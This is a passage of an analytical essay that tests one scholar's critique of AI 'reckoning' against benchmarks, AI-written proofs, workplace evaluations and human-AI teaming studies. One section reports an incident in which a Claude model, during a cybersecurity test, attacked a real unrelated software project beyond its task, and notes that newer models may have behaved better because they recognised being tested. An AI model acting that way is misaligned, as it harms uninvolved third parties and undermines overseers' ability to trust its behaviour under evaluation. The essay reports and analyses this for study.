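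Liu seems to have held both hopeful and skeptical views for about a decade, with the emphasis varying by occasion. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that language models persuaded him to soften his view. In 2016, before ChatGPT, he wrote that a future strong AI would include subjective processes such as reckoning. Even the 2022 column blamed existing mathematics for part of the gap. The word "uncrossable" comes from a short newspaper piece in English and may be stronger than what he would have written in a journal.

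His diagnosis and remedy stayed the same. He held throughout that AI computes, people judge what matters, and the best results come from combining them. This consistency is little evidence that his theory is right, because he does not examine GPT-4, o1 and R1 in turn in any of these texts or explain why each still lacked reckoning.

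## How the critique fares against opposing views and recent evidence

Liu's opponents judge intelligence by what a system can do. People judge each other the same way, since nobody can directly observe another person's understanding. On this view, anyone who says that a capable program lacks something has to name a task that it performs worse as a result. Language models have strengthened this position by repeatedly gaining abilities that sceptics had thought only people could have.

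### Two Chinese optimists

Li Deyi, a computer engineer at China's Academy of Military Sciences, argues that machine intelligence does not differ in kind from human intelligence. His article *智创未来，未来已来* ("Intelligence creates the future, and the future is here") appeared in January 2026 in *Science & Technology Review*, which published Liu's latest article two months later. Li writes that both kinds of intelligence rest on matter, energy, structure and time, and that the core of cognition in both is the ability to learn, explain things and solve problems. He complains that people have defended the old boundary around human thought since researchers first proposed AI, and still tend to say that machine intelligence isn't "real".

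Li's main example is the number π. Around the year 500, the Chinese mathematician Zu Chongzhi calculated it to seven decimal places, and by 2011 computers had reached a trillion. Li points out that nobody doubts the machine's digits. But this doesn't count against Liu's position, since he has always granted that machines compute. Li also comes close to Liu's view when he urges researchers to go beyond the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and develop kinds of intelligence that are hard to compute, based on memory and bodily interaction. Unlike Liu, he expects engineers to build them into machines.

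Language researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology had taken a similar position three years earlier. Their *ChatGPT 调研报告* ("ChatGPT research report"), dated 6 March 2023, presents ChatGPT as a solid step towards AGI but also records many mistakes. In one puzzle, an employer divides 65 recruits among seven departments, and the administrative department gets more than any other. ChatGPT answered that the smallest number the department could get was 33, but the correct answer is 11.

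The Harbin researchers also held that a system needs sight, hearing and touch, and has to deal with the physical world and human society, before it can truly understand concepts. Liu would agree, but the researchers expected that a ChatGPT with pictures and sound, combined with a body, would become AGI in the near future. Liu therefore disagrees with Li and the Harbin group more about whether a machine can have intelligence on its own than about what intelligence requires.

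### A sceptic who wants a different machine

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, answered the optimists in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, an essay for the Chinese science site Fanpu soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He warns against judging intelligence by behaviour, citing ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used ready-made templates and still convinced many users that it was intelligent. He concludes that a program cannot become intelligent by imitating human language, even if developers add data from senses and movement, so he would reject the Harbin group's remedy too.

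Liu grants that machines have logic but says they lack the rest of intelligence, while Wang argues that ChatGPT lacks logic as well. A valid argument holds for any subject. If A is B and B is C, then A is C, whatever the letters stand for. But ChatGPT reasoned well on subjects with plenty of training text and badly on others, which Wang takes as a sign that it was copying how people talk. This inference is weaker than it looks, because how well people reason also depends on the subject. Most people fail a well-known card puzzle about an abstract if-then rule but solve it easily when the rule concerns who may drink alcohol.

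Wang also believes that a machine can be generally intelligent. He has spent decades on NARS, a program meant to reason with limited knowledge and resources. He would let it use a language model as a source of information and an interface. Liu would not consider any program on its own better than another.

Wang predicted in his essay that a system of this kind would probably be useless for solving problems "beyond the current human consensus", a claim that later events could test.

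### Unfamiliar tasks

A benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation comes close to testing one part of reckoning, the ability to cope without fixed rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells with a few keys or mouse clicks. The player must work out how the game works and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from books would help as little as possible.

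The score for each level compares the player's moves with those of a typical person who completed it:

level score = (human moves ÷ program's moves)²

If the person needed 10 moves, a program that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. The foundation caps the credit for beating people and gives later levels more weight. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that the average person would.

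In March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the record was 7.78% by July. Scores then jumped with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and rose further in November.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's adapter |
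|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The last two columns differ in the harness, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it remembers from one move to the next. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9% result, and the headline suggests that the result is not really the model's. That seems too harsh, since the adapter supplies memory but no advice about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

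With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Scores from systems built specially for the benchmark call for some caution, such as the 72.56% with which Tufa Labs won this year's competition (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), but Astra is a general-purpose model.

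These results count against Liu's claim that rules and data cannot cope with the unfamiliar, but only for one kind of unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and it notes that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals. The enemy at Liu's river crossing is trying to outwit an opponent, whereas a guard in a maze game just patrols by fixed rules. The games also don't require the player to judge whether winning is worth what it would take.

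Astra's notes give some evidence about understanding. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where things were, how they interacted and the required order of actions. We would say that a person who did this with a new board game understood it. Liu could still class the notation as computation, since it consists of explicit rules, but he would have to accept that computation can handle situations nobody has explained. The notes do not show whether the model has anything corresponding to the inner side of understanding that he describes in his 2023 preface.

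### Creativity and discovery

In his 2026 article, Liu classes the tensor equations in Einstein's work on relativity as computation and the thought experiment of chasing a beam of light as reckoning, and he says Einstein relied more on the latter. The example conflates two theories, because the light beam led to special relativity in 1905, while the tensor equations belong to general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Liu's point that calculation alone does not make a discovery is still clear.

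On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step.

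Specialists had failed to prove this for more than four decades, so the models cannot have copied the answer from their training text. Wang's prediction was wrong, at least for today's successors of ChatGPT. The proofs are also a problem for Liu. Checking a proof means following rules, but people usually attribute finding one to insight, which Liu illustrates with the apple and the light beam.

The remaining part of his argument concerns the choice of question. People had stated the conjecture and decided that it mattered. *ARC-AGI-3* makes the related point that AI reasoning works best in fields that the training data covers well and where answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. The paper's April 2026 version also put "paradigm-shifting innovation" well out of reach for machines. A proof of a known conjecture doesn't refute that, because such innovation also requires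 noticing that something needs explaining, as Einstein did.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test closer to Liu's example. Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Success would be impressive, but it would test Liu's claim less directly than it seems to, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that someone in free fall does not feel their own weight. The system would start with the leaps of imagination that Liu admires and would have to find the geometry and equations. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on.

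Neither test settles what the system understands. A correct proof establishes that a theorem is true, regardless of how the model found it. A better test would be whether the model can identify the idea that made the proof work and then apply that idea to a problem nobody has connected with it.

### Judgement in everyday work

Language models do less well on the many office tasks that, unlike games and theorems, have no right answer to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

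The ways the models failed fit Liu's account better than their scores do. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. Deciding which results matter is close to what Liu means by judgement, and the models evidently lacked it despite their success on benchmarks.

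But Hong used tasks from a single organisation, which also set the standard. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. A gap of 17 points between two models also suggests that this kind of judgement comes in degrees, which one would not expect if programs lacked it altogether.

### Knowing that an act is harmful

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, bears on values and intention. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and it says that no harm resulted. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet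 when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

This incident partly supports Liu. The model could state the value judgement but did not act on it. In his terms, it had arguably learned as a *fact* that people consider such acts harmful, without holding the value. The incident is also a good practical reason for his advice that people should keep decisions about value for themselves.

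It does not show that the model had no values. People often do what they know to be wrong, and philosophers since Plato have argued about how this is possible, but they have not concluded that such people value nothing. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less, so training may be able to close the gap between a model's statements and its actions. But the newer models' outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, and recognizing the test may be why they behaved better.

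The incident counts against Liu on intention. People had given Mythos 5 its task, just as they gave AlphaGo its goal, but the model chose means that nobody had asked for and acted on them in the outside world. Whether or not this counts as intention, it had the same practical effects. Liu expects machines to lack both purpose and value judgement, but this system pursued a goal persistently while badly misjudging what the goal was worth.

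### People and machines together

Liu's remedy implies that people and machines together should do better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two working together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It did better than both when people alone had outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people.

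Combining people and AI tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image. This is awkward for Liu, who wants people to keep making the decisions. But many of these decisions were classifications, such as whether a hotel review was fake, which his theory treats as questions of fact. The experiments had also appeared by mid-2023, so few involved a program like ChatGPT.

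Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots by giving 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asking what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group without them. Users often left out important details or did not follow correct suggestions. Liu is right that the result depends on the interaction and not just on the program, but here the interaction produced much worse results than the program did alone.

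The ARC-AGI-3 games provide better evidence for combining people and models, because the people contributed a method and did not intervene in each move. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write the game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and then plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with this harness, although the team reran the games with weaker scores and kept the better result.

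In July, people supplied a method for investigating the unknown and the machine carried it out, much as Liu recommends. By September, Astra was building such models of the games without being told to. Liu expected machines to steer only in non-critical matters, and taking over a method of inquiry is a bigger shift than that.

These comparisons all use tasks with answers that experimenters can score, so they don't test the part of Liu's proposal that concerns values. A patient deciding whether a few more months of life are worth a harsh treatment may know less medicine than the chatbot and may even predict her own reactions badly, but she still has the right to decide, however well the chatbot scores.
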